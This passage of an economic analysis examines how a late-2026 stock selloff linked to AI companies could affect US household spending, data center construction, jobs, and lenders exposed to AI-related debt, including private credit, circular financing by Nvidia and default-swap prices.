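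Relative to the size of the economy, a $10 trillion loss would be about half of what households lost between 2006 and 2009. Half of that earlier loss was on housing, and Bivens estimates that housing wealth affects spending two to three times as much as share wealth does. On those assumptions, the earlier losses reduced spending by three to four times as much as his scenario would.

### What the November losses imply

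If spending falls by 2 cents for each dollar lost, the worldwide loss of about $9 trillion implies a reduction of $180 billion, but this overstates the effect on the United States. Investors in Seoul, Tokyo, London and elsewhere bore a large part of the loss, and foreigners also own many American shares. Universities, insurers, companies and pension funds bore some of the rest. Their losses can eventually reach households, but not in the way the formula assumes. The figure also leaves out the partial recovery by early December.

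A better starting point is the shares that American households own. If those shares fell by 11.6%, as the S&P 500 did between its record and its low, households lost $4.6 trillion by Bivens's count of their holdings, or $6.6 trillion by the broader count. The table uses a round figure of $5 trillion for the loss and a GDP of about $33 trillion.

| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Yearly cut in spending | Share of GDP |
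|---|---|---|---|
| RSM, both versions | 0.8 to 1.7 | $40 billion to $85 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Beach and colleagues, shares only | About 1 | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Bivens | 2 | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $160 billion | 0.5% |
| Oxford Economics, via Fortune | 5 | $250 billion | 0.8% |

Households would make these cuts only if share prices had stayed at their low. By 4 December the same households were down about $2.9 trillion. A cut of 2 cents for each dollar lost would reduce their spending by less than $60 billion, or under 0.2% of GDP.

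The economist Menzie Chinn did a similar calculation in *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (Econbrowser, 2026), two days after the rout of 5 November. Chinn assumed that households lost $3 trillion and would spend 2.6 cents less for each dollar lost, which comes to about $80 billion. That is small next to the $22.5 trillion that Americans spend each year. It may still be too high, because the 2.6 cents comes from the Fed staff's work on all household wealth, and their rate for shares alone would give about $30 billion.

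Consumer spending had grown by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter. A cut of $100 billion is about 0.4% of consumer spending, and simply subtracting it would leave growth of about 2.1%. Chinn concluded in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that the loss of wealth would not by itself turn GDP growth negative.

But this subtraction overstates the remaining growth, because some of that 2.5% came from earlier rises in share prices. Bigot and Espic estimated that growing wealth accounted for about half of the growth in consumer spending in 2025. If the proportion was similar in 2026, flat share prices would eventually take more than a percentage point off the growth rate. Together with the $100 billion cut, that would leave growth of about 0.8%. This is a pessimistic case, because households were probably still increasing their spending in response to earlier gains when the selloff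 began, but it shows that spending could slow a lot even if share prices didn't fall again.

Two broader estimates, which don't rely on the household formula, give somewhat larger effects. Goldman Sachs calculated that each 10% fall in the stock market takes 0.45 percentage points off GDP growth, according to investingLive's *Goldman Sachs say a stock market plunge could reduce US GDP growth* (2024). By that estimate, the loss of growth would be about 0.5 points based on share prices at the November low, and 0.3 points based on prices on 4 December. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that a 20% rise in share prices increases total US pay by at least 1.7% after two years if the Federal Reserve doesn't respond. By the same ratio, a lasting 11.6% fall would reduce total pay by about 1%. The Fed would probably respond, so the true effect should be smaller.

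### What retirement savers stood to lose

The median American family with shares held $52,000 in 2022, including funds and retirement accounts, according to a personal finance article carried by radio station KBEW 98 Country. If all of that was in an S&P 500 fund, the family was down about $6,000 at the November low and $3,500 by 4 December. For the median shareholding family in the bottom half, the loss at the low was about $1,500. Actual losses were probably larger, because the index rose around 80% between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025 and most people's holdings will have grown with it. Savers whose retirement funds also held bonds lost a smaller percentage.

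How much a fall in share prices hurts retirement savers depends mostly on their age. A 35-year-old who keeps contributing to a retirement account buys shares at lower prices and has decades for them to recover. Retirees may have to sell at the low price to pay their bills, and they won't benefit from any later recovery in the shares they sold. Traditional pensions are different because the employer has promised a fixed amount and has to make up any shortfall.

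Older Americans had a great deal at stake in 2026. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over had become the country's wealthiest age group, helped by the stock market, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Their net worth had grown 37% in three years, as reported in CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.*

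### Why the effect could be larger or smaller

The aging population is one reason to expect falling share prices to reduce spending more than in the past. Oxford Economics expects the effect to grow as retirees make up more of the population, because they live partly off their investments. The JPMorganChase Institute's *More U.S. households are supporting spending by drawing on investment wealth* also suggests a larger effect.

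The formula also covers only the first round of cuts. When a family cancels a kitchen renovation, the builder earns less and so spends less too. RSM assumes these later rounds raise the total to about 1.75 times the original cut, which would turn $100 billion into $175 billion. But some of the cuts would fall on imports, so American GDP would drop by less than that.

Fear could reduce spending more than the direct loss of wealth does. People who see headlines about a crash may worry about their jobs even if they own no shares, and banks may lend less. Econbrowser warned that a disorderly fall in the markets would probably raise uncertainty, which itself reduces spending. Standard estimates of how share prices affect spending mostly reflect ordinary market movements, so they are least reliable in a panic.

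However, the November fall was short and fairly shallow. The smallest fall that Mitra and Rapach studied was 25%, more than twice as deep as November's, and they projected drops in spending that were large by historical standards. Jeffrey Korzenik, chief economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Marketplace that only a serious decline would have a big impact on spending. Even at the low, the S&P 500 was slightly higher than at the start of the year. People who hadn't yet raised their spending in response to the spring and summer gains had little reason to cut it when those gains disappeared.

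### Spending since the selloff

*Nvidia Isn’t the Problem. Why Are Stock Markets Really Falling?* (Spivak, 2026) reports that retail sales slowed in October, with lower spending on cars and furniture. Worried households postpone such purchases first. But the worst share losses came in November, so the wealth effect is unlikely to explain much of the slowdown. Spivak, who writes for a brokerage's website, thought instead that weak consumer spending was one reason shares fell.

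The day after the low, the former JPMorgan Chase economist Anthony Chan reconsidered his forecast for holiday sales in *Santa's Stock Portfolio Just Took a Hit* (Chan, 2026), weighing the fall in share prices against cheaper gasoline. Cheaper gasoline helps almost every driver, including the many who own no shares, while the stock losses fell mainly on richer households that can keep spending. In early December there was still no official figure for November sales, because the government normally publishes retail sales in the middle of the following month.

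## What a slowdown in data center building would take from the economy

A fall in share prices also makes it harder for the companies to raise money, so they may build less. Four companies alone planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them. Losing part of that spending would slow US growth, but the effect would be much smaller than the cut itself because so much of the equipment is imported.

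### From share prices to building sites

A company that wants to build a data center can use its own profits, borrow, or sell new shares. Selling shares gets more expensive as soon as the price falls. If the price halves, the company has to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. Lenders usually charge more interest too, because a company with a lower market value is less able to repay its debts by selling shares.

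Higher borrowing costs make some projects unprofitable. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and is expected to earn 11% of that, or $1.1 billion, each year after running costs. If the company borrows the whole sum at 9%, it pays $900 million a year in interest and keeps $200 million. At 12%, it would pay $1.2 billion and lose $100 million a year, so it probably would not build.

A slowdown in data center building affects GDP and employment only after a delay. Developers first put off buying land and applying for permits, which has little effect on either. Contractors then have fewer projects to start, and chipmakers lose orders later still, because servers are installed when a building is nearly ready. Companies usually finish the data centers they have started, since a half-built one earns nothing. Even a lasting fall in share prices in November 2026 would therefore have had little effect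 on construction until well into 2027.

### How much the companies plan to spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what the four largest builders tell investors about their capital spending. Their plans for 2026 grew during the year:

| Company | 2026 plan, as of October | Change since January, between midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | up $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | up $20 billion |
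| Microsoft | $170 billion | up about $30 billion, from Fitzgerald's own January estimate |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | up $15 billion |
| All four | $720–740 billion | up about $85 billion |

In the third quarter the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Published totals for 2026 vary mainly because they cover different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. The research firm TrendForce forecast $957 billion for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

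The "more than $1 trillion" often quoted for 2027 is a forecast, not a sum of company plans. In October the companies gave no figures for 2027. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expected its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thought, based on such statements, that a combined trillion dollars was likely. 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reports that the credit rating agency S&P expected more than $1.3 trillion from six companies, the same four plus Oracle and SpaceX. TrendForce forecast over $1.5 trillion for its nine companies. All three forecasts came before the rout of 5 November and count spending worldwide, only part of which takes place in the United States.

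### Why hyperscalers and neoclouds react differently

Hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centers out of their large incomes from advertising, online shopping and software. Free cash flow, the cash a business has left after its running costs and capital spending, measures how comfortably they can do so. Over the year to September 2026, the four companies in the table together covered their capital spending with $62 billion left over, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

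In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they brought in. Google was short by $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and built up an inventory of its own AI chips to sell. S&P expected negative free cash flow for its six companies in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Roberts (2026), in *AI*, concludes that the hyperscalers will have to rely increasingly on borrowing and selling shares. In late 2026, the companies were still funding their spending mostly from profits, but less so than before.

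Even so, a rise in interest rates hurts hyperscalers far less than neoclouds. Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter. If it borrowed the $9.1 billion shortfall and rates were three percentage points higher, it would pay about $270 million a year in extra interest. A neocloud that spent the same amount and borrowed four-fifths of it would pay an extra $1.2 billion a year, without Google's other profits to cover the cost. EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) cites James Sullivan, a research head at JPMorgan, as saying that raising money had become substantially more expensive for neoclouds than for hyperscalers. Neoclouds also have to buy chips before they can earn money by renting them out, so they can't wait for cheaper loans if they have already promised the capacity to customers.

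Hyperscalers have also committed to large amounts of future spending. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending plan for 2026. It had another $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. These commitments run over several years and cover energy, inventory and equipment. They make it expensive for a company to stop building suddenly, even if its shareholders want it to.

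The two groups also depend on each other, because hyperscalers rent some of their capacity from neoclouds. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. In early November it was tightening oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Reuters. If neoclouds run short of money, some of the hyperscalers' expansion will be delayed.

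### Why Amazon rose and CoreWeave fell after the election

On 4 November, the day after the Democrats' victory, Amazon's shares rose as much as 7.4%, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta gained between 2% and 6.3%. CoreWeave fell about 10%. Applied Digital and IREN, two smaller companies that were borrowing to expand, were among those that lost between 6% and 13%.

According to Reuters' *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally* (2026), investors were betting that limits on new data centers would help the largest companies. Computing power would stay scarce, so the data centers they already owned could earn more. The companies would also spend less on building, which had used up most of their spare cash. Art Hogan of the investment firm B. Riley Wealth said their existing data centers were "more valuable now" because there wasn't going to be an overbuild.

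Scarcity should also raise the value of the data centers CoreWeave owns. But much of its share price probably depended on sites it hadn't built yet, and it needs the income from new sites to support its debts. A pause could also help its rivals. JPMorgan's asset management arm pointed out in October that strong hyperscalers could buy assets or computing capacity cheaply if weaker firms scaled back.

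Other share price changes that day fit the same explanation. Apple, which has avoided heavy AI spending but suffers from the high memory prices that data centers cause, rose nearly 7%. Micron, which makes memory chips, fell 7%.

The explanation works only for a mild slowdown, which markets were expecting at that point, according to Subhani (2026) in *Democrats' midterm sweep puts AI boom to the test*. A long freeze would hurt hyperscalers too. Amazon had just told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would be very hard without new data centers. The hyperscalers' shares fell with the rest on 5 November, so investors may have reached the same conclusion within a day.

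### Whether companies cut their plans after the selloff

No hyperscaler appears to have cut its spending plans between the election and early December. This is only weak evidence of confidence, because these companies normally update their plans with quarterly results, which were next due in late January. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction came in October, before the worst of the selling, and the company blamed late deliveries, not its share price. On 11 November Morgan Stanley expected the large cloud companies to mostly keep to their plans, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

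Forecasts for smaller companies did fall. 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm cut its forecast of capital spending by neoclouds and data center developers by about 40%, to $754.8 billion for 2027 to 2030. It cited more expensive capital, difficulty getting permits and construction delays. The cut implies about $500 billion less spending over the four years, or $125 billion a year. If all of that had been planned for the United States, it would be about 0.4% of GDP each year, or roughly 0.1% after subtracting imports. Hyperscalers might also take over some of the abandoned projects.

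Some investors were still funding neoclouds. On the day that forecast was reported, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would buy another $3 billion of its shares, after investing $1 billion in April.

### How much 2028 capacity is at risk

Builders measure a data center by the electric power it can use. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that 33.8 GW would open during 2027 in the 20 states adding the most. Roughly three-quarters of that was already under construction. For 2028 it forecast 62.2 GW across the whole country, most of which builders hadn't started. The Japanese bank Nomura also expected slow permits to affect 2028 much more than 2027.

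UBS estimates that pauses in building could put about 30% of 2028 capacity at risk. This estimate concerns these later projects. Reuters published the percentage without the assumptions behind it, such as which states would stop issuing permits, for how long, and whether "at risk" meant delayed or cancelled. 30% of SemiAnalysis's forecast would be about 19 GW.

UBS's estimate may mostly reflect a pause in Texas. The state's governor-elect had proposed a pause on new permits, and Dan Ives, a technology analyst at Yorkville Ives, expected 25% to 30% of data center capacity to come from there. A full year without new projects in Texas alone could produce a figure close to UBS's. The match may be a coincidence, and a shorter pause across more states could give the same result.

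Other banks' estimates differ widely. Goldman Sachs warned that short moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US expansion, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Morgan Stanley expected only about 5 GW, or 8% of SemiAnalysis's total for 2028, to open a year late, in 2029. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Goldman and UBS estimated how much capacity a pause could affect, while Morgan Stanley estimated how much would be delayed. Morgan Stanley's estimate is the more useful kind for judging the effect on the economy. A data center that opens a year late moves spending from one year to the next, which lowers growth at first and raises it afterwards.

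UBS had said in August that US data center building was unlikely to stop, according to 新浪财经's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆* (2026). It expected investment in AI computing to reach about 3% of GDP by 2027. Cancelled projects also do not always mean lower spending. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports at least $260 billion of cancellations amid local opposition during 2026, but the largest companies set spending records that year.

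### What slower building would do to GDP

Suppose data center spending in the United States rises from $600 billion in one year to $840 billion in the next, close to its actual rate in autumn 2026. In a $33 trillion economy, the increase of $240 billion is worth 0.7% of GDP. If three-quarters of it goes on imports, as Jason Furman assumed, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to growth. What happens in the following year depends on how spending changes from $840 billion:

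| Spending in the following year | Change | Effect on growth, ignoring imports | Effect after subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,080 billion | up $240 billion | +0.7 points | +0.2 points |
| $840 billion | none | 0 | 0 |
| $630 billion | down a quarter | −0.6 points | −0.2 points |
| $84 billion | down nine-tenths | −2.3 points | −0.6 points |

In the second row, the 0.2 points disappear, and an economy that had been growing at 2.2% would grow at 2.0%. If spending fell by a quarter, the economy would lose those 0.2 points and the cut itself would subtract more, leaving growth at about 1.9%. The near-total stop in the last row would leave it at about 1.4%. These figures cover only direct effects, so they leave out what laid-off workers would stop buying and the further fall in share prices that would almost certainly come with a stop.

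How much a drop in imports offsets the loss to GDP depends on what companies cut. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% went to data centers. Based on Furman's import shares for computers and construction, a $10 billion spending cut reduces American GDP by about $1 billion if it falls on servers and about $9 billion if it falls on construction.

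A permit freeze would stop construction first and server orders later, so its early effect on GDP would be large for each dollar of lost spending. But less is spent on construction than on servers. Roberts puts spending on private data center construction at $37 billion up to July 2026. If that covers the first seven months of the year, the annual rate was about $63 billion, or 0.2% of GDP.

### Construction jobs

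Goldman Sachs estimated that employment in the types of construction exposed to data centers had grown by 319,000 since 2022, beyond the broader trend in construction. The bank's June estimate was 212,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Some of the extra workers may not be working on data centers, and some would have had other jobs if nobody had built data centers.

If all 319,000 lost their jobs and found no others, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, because the US labor force is about 170 million. That would not be enough to cause a recession. Roberts cites a larger estimate from LinkedIn, that AI investment has created 750,000 jobs since 2023. But the median salary in LinkedIn's AI-related job listings was about $180,000, so many of these are probably technical jobs that don't depend directly on construction.

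The losses would be more noticeable because other hiring weakened while Goldman's figure rose. That figure grew by 107,000 in six months, or about 18,000 a month, though revisions may explain some of the increase. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but nonresidential building contractors in trades such as electrical work still added 8,800 jobs. Ariane Curtis of the forecasting firm Capital Economics called employment related to data centers the one continuing "bright spot".

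These jobs also end when the buildings are finished, so employment holds steady only if new sites keep opening. The proposed pause in Texas would reportedly exempt projects already under construction, so electricians there could keep working through much of 2027 and then have no new sites to move to.

### A trickle or another record year

The economist Dean Baker, who warned early about the US housing bubble of the 2000s, expects a much sharper slowdown. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, published the day before the election, Baker (2026) wrote that if the boom goes bust, investment in data centers "will slow to a trickle". Baker put AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, about 3% of GDP, and noted that much of it is spent on imports. If imports make up three-quarters of it, losing nearly all of this investment would directly reduce GDP by about 0.7%. Baker expected a larger loss from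 households, whose spending would fall by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year.

That forecast is about a crash far deeper than November's. Baker was describing a loss of $30 trillion to $40 trillion in a stock market worth about $80 trillion, whereas the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its record at its low. In a crash of that size, neoclouds might be unable to borrow at all, and hyperscalers' shareholders would press them to save cash. It is plausible that data center building would then slow to a trickle, though probably not at once, because many sites were under construction and the companies had already committed to large purchases.

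Most analysts were describing a milder situation. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports their view that AI capital spending would probably remain robust in 2027 despite the election. The best evidence for this is the share of 2027 capacity already under construction. Their forecasts are less reliable for 2028 because most projects planned for that year still need permits, money or both.

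Spending can also set a record and still add less to growth than before. The four largest builders spent roughly $400 billion in 2025 and planned $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, an increase of about $330 billion. If they reach $1 trillion in 2027, the increase will be about $270 billion, nearly a fifth smaller. TrendForce instead forecasts a larger dollar increase in 2027 than in 2026. But in early December Torsten Slok of Apollo said growth in the hyperscalers' AI spending might already have peaked.

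## How losses could spread through lenders and investors

Based on the estimates so far, neither lower household spending nor slower building would be likely to cause a recession alone. A financial crisis could do more damage than either, and Reich was also worried about how AI companies raise money. Falling share prices seldom start a financial crisis, but unpaid debts can if the lenders who lose money have borrowed heavily themselves. By late 2026 AI companies and data center developers owed well over $1 trillion, and the weakest of them could borrow only at very high interest rates. Their debts are still small compared with the mortgages behind the 2008 crisis, but much of the lending is private, so it is hard to tell who would bear the losses.

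### Why unpaid debts do more harm than falling shares

A company doesn't have to repay its shareholders, so if it fails, they lose their money and the loss usually ends there. Loans have to be repaid on schedule, and the lender often owes the same money to someone else. If a lender makes $100 of loans using $10 of its own money and $90 it borrowed, and its customers fail to repay $12, it has only $88 to repay the $90. Its own lenders may then have trouble paying their debts. Those who expect this ask for their money early, and the lender has to sell assets quickly, which lowers prices for everyone who owns similar ones.

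In his paper for the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens uses this difference to explain two earlier crashes. Dotcom companies had raised most of their money by selling shares, so when firms like Pets.com failed, shareholders lost their money but the financial system held up. The housing boom relied on loans secured by the houses, which lenders could take if borrowers didn't pay. When house prices fell, this collateral lost value just as borrowers stopped paying.

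Bivens thought the AI boom was less fragile than the housing boom because companies were paying for most of it out of profits. His figures showed that US business as a whole could still cover nearly all of its investment without loans or new shares, but they ran only to the end of 2025. The four largest builders' spare cash fell by 70% over the year to September 2026. Weak borrowers also don't show up in national totals. Apple's profits raise the total, for example, but don't help CoreWeave repay its loans. Bivens acknowledged that the financial sector "is great at hiding risks" from this kind of data.

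### Who lends to a data center, and who repays the loan

Project Jupiter, a planned data center campus in New Mexico, shows how one loan can depend on several companies. It is part of Stargate, a program run by OpenAI, the investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital is developing the site for Oracle, which will provide computing power to OpenAI. The lenders therefore depend on rent from Oracle, which depends on payments from OpenAI.

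In deals like this, the developer usually sets up a separate company to own the site and borrow the money. Lenders have a claim on the land, the buildings and the rent, but usually not on the developer's other property. Banks provide the construction loan and sell parts of it to other lenders. The Dutch bank ING held a $25 million share of one loan for the New Mexico site.

In *The Coming AI Meltdown*, an opinion piece for the liberal magazine The American Prospect, Kuttner (2026) says Oracle owes $18 billion on the deal. More likely, the project company owes the loan and Oracle owes the rent that repays it. According to Kuttner, Oracle notified Blue Owl in September that it would be unable to make its payments on time. Oracle cited permit delays and protests and invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company when events such as wars or storms prevent it from doing what it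 promised. Kuttner found that courts had been skeptical of similar claims.

After a building opens, its owner can replace the bank loan with bonds, which insurers and pension funds often buy. *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal* (Coen, 2026) reports that on 19 November, the day before the stock market's low, Blue Owl was preparing a $513 million mortgage bond to buy a new data center in northern Virginia. Amazon rents that building and could pay the rent from its other businesses even if the site earned nothing. The New Mexico lenders rely on a much weaker tenant, Oracle. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, the grade for bonds with a substantial risk of default. S&P also named OpenAI as a credit risk.

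### What lenders could recover

If a tenant stops paying, the lenders can look for a new one or sell the site. A finished building with a power connection should keep much of its value, especially if new permits become scarce, but an unfinished building is worth far less.

Chips are poor collateral because they lose value quickly. Each new generation does more work for the same electricity, so customers pay less to rent older chips. CoreWeave and several hyperscalers spread the cost of their servers over about six years in their accounts. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic.

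Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with an $80 million loan, which it repays evenly over five years. After two years it still owes $48 million. If the chips lose their value evenly over six years, they are worth $67 million at that point, which is enough to cover the debt. If they lose it over three years, they are worth only $33 million. If the neocloud then stopped paying, the lender would lose about $15 million, nearly a third of what it was owed. The loss would be larger if several neoclouds failed together, because the sale of so many used chips would push down their price.

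Lenders to neoclouds therefore rely heavily on customer contracts. CoreWeave had more than $51 billion of debt and other obligations in October, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report. The company told worried investors that its customers had signed contracts worth $104 billion, and that this was enough to cover its debt commitments. But some of that income depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the service (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points*, 2026). CoreWeave also has to pay for electricity, staff and new chips out of the same $104 billion.

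### How a loss would reach funds, insurers, banks and pensions

Private credit means loans made by investment funds and insurers rather than by banks or through public bond markets. The funds get their money from pension funds, insurers, university endowments and wealthy individuals, and many also borrow from banks.

Take a data center that cost $1 billion. The developer put in $200 million and a private credit fund lent $800 million, half of it from the fund's investors and half borrowed from a bank. If the tenant fails and the lenders have to sell the building, the losses depend on the sale price:

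| Sale price | Developer loses | Fund's investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $650 million | $200 million | $150 million, or 38% | Nothing |
| $350 million | $200 million | $400 million, or all of it | $50 million, or 13% |

The bank is fairly safe because the developer and the fund's investors lose their money first. The investors' percentage loss is larger because the fund borrowed. A real fund holds many loans, so one failure would cause a much smaller percentage loss than in this example. But loans to AI companies could default at the same time.

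Investors might not learn of the losses for some time, because private funds' loans rarely trade and managers estimate their value. According to a report by the rating agency Moody's, covered by ThinkAdvisor (2026), losses might not come to light until investors tried to withdraw their money. Many funds limit withdrawals and can suspend them, and the loans' collateral could lose much of its value during a suspension. However, a fund that can refuse withdrawals doesn't have to sell everything at once.

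Life insurers invest customers' premiums for decades, so they can hold loans that are hard to sell. But Dayen (2026) argues in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that some insurers have become "dumping grounds for bad loans". Many private credit firms belong to groups that also own life insurers, so a group can arrange a loan and place it with its own insurer. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds use money from other insurers to pay its customers, usually up to a fixed limit.

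Pension funds could lose money on private credit and shares at the same time. Taxpayers would ultimately have to make up the shortfall in public employees' pensions.

### How much AI companies owe

There is no official total for AI-related debt, and the published figures overlap. In October 2025, JPMorgan counted about $1.2 trillion of bonds from AI-related companies with good credit ratings, including money they borrowed for purposes other than AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent AI companies more than $200 billion. Borrowing grew quickly during 2026, so the total by December was probably closer to $2 trillion.

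Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in the main index of highly rated US corporate debt in July, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. If Oracle's rating fell one more notch, many funds allowed to hold only highly rated bonds would have to sell. The junk bond market is much smaller and might not absorb so many bonds without a sharp fall in price.

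Far more borrowing may follow. A Brookings Institution study that Kuttner cites estimates that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion through 2032, much of it financed with debt. *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that Americans would need to spend $3.5 trillion on AI by 2032 to justify that cost. That is about 70 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026.

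### How Nvidia finances its own customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to CoreWeave and owns some of its shares, including $2 billion worth bought in January 2026. Under a September 2025 agreement initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia must also pay through April 2032 for any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers.

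If CoreWeave spends that $2 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $2 billion of sales paid for with its own money. The sales are real, because CoreWeave receives chips it can earn money from, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers using their own money. The guarantee on unsold capacity also makes CoreWeave look safer to lenders than it would if it relied only on its other customers.

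These deals help both companies while business is good, but would hurt both if demand fell. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, lose money on its CoreWeave shares and have to pay for unused capacity. Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, had a similar problem after the dotcom boom, when customers it had lent to went bankrupt. The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that the risk is greater because a handful of buyers account for much of the AI market, so trouble at one can spread to the rest.

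These sums are small for Nvidia. The $2 billion investment was less than 2% of its revenue in the quarter it reported in November. CoreWeave depends on the relationship much more than Nvidia does. The largest plan of this kind was Nvidia's September 2025 proposal to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The proposal was only a statement of intent, so the $100 billion doesn't count as money that changed hands.

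### What default insurance cost in the autumn

A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a fee of 1,000 basis points is $10 a year for every $100 of debt.

The fee gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. Traders usually assume that lenders would recover 40% of their money and lose the other 60%:

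Chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5 × yearly fee ÷ 0.6)

| Borrower | Date in 2026 | Yearly fee per $100 of debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Mid-October | $10.38 | 58% |
| CoreWeave | 25 November, at the day's high | $15.34 | 72% |
| Oracle | July | $1.98 | 15% |
| Oracle | 24 November | $3.56 | 26% |
| Oracle | 4 December | $3.85 | 27% |

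CoreWeave's fee reached a record on 25 November, after its largest one-day rise in the data firm ICE's records, according to the Chinese news service 财联社. Fees for Oracle, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX also reached records that day. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, gives a lower fee for CoreWeave on the same date, $13.14 per $100, with an implied default risk of 68%. The two figures probably differ because they come from different data or different times of day.

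These percentages are almost certainly too high as forecasts. Sellers charge extra for the risk of paying out in a crisis, when they would be losing money elsewhere too. Banks that have lent to a company also buy swaps to protect themselves, which can push up the fee even if the company's prospects haven't changed. Still, the near doubling of Oracle's fee between July and early December is informative.

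Investors were worried well before the election. In mid-October, the cost of insuring US technology debt was at a record, and data centers that depended on future revenue were under particular strain, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). Jacobin reports that trading in swaps on major AI companies had more than quadrupled between July and September. CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to prices that investors associate with a serious risk of default.

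### Whether companies could still borrow

On 5 November, the day of the record market loss, Bloomberg reported that ING was trying to sell about $500 million of data center loans. The package contained more than ten loans, including the $25 million share of the New Mexico loan and debt tied to the data center operators Vantage and CyrusOne. It was one of the first auctions of only data center debt, according to 财联社's *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026). Sing Tao Daily reported that by 18 November the French bank Société Générale was selling too, and that the two banks hoped to sell up to $800 million.

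That is a small amount for banks of their size, and banks often sell loans to make room for new ones. But the timing suggests they were worried about the election's effect on construction. Selling the loans also just transfers the risk, possibly to a private fund that discloses less than a bank.

Oracle's borrowing costs also rose. On 4 December the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The yield is the yearly return from buying the bond at its current price, so it rises when the price falls. At that yield, a five-year bond with 5% interest sells for about $86 per $100 of debt. Oracle's payments on its existing bonds don't change, but new borrowing at a similar rate would cost about $85 million a year in interest for each $1 billion borrowed.

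Stronger borrowers could still raise money. Blue Owl's bond for the Amazon building was in preparation during the worst week of the selloff, Anthropic went ahead with its share offering, and CoreWeave found a buyer for $3 billion of new shares. News that OpenAI had postponed its share offering came in June, well before the selloff. No large AI borrower appears to have defaulted by early December. High fees and yields can help cause a default, however, because a company that has to replace old loans at much higher rates has less money left to repay its debt.

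### "Brace for Impact" and the comparison with 2008

The fullest warning about these debts is *Brace for Impact*, which the Open Markets Institute wrote with Americans for Financial Reform and published two weeks before the election. It argues that weaknesses in the financial system could turn an AI crash into a financial crisis. Both groups campaign for tighter regulation of large companies and finance.

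*New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report arguing that AI companies are few, closely connected and dependent on debts they may be unable to repay. The report claims that financiers are repackaging "speculative data center debt" for pension funds and endowments, much as they did with subprime mortgages, the loans to risky home buyers that set off the 2008 crisis. It also accuses the Trump administration and financial regulators of removing protections that would limit the damage.

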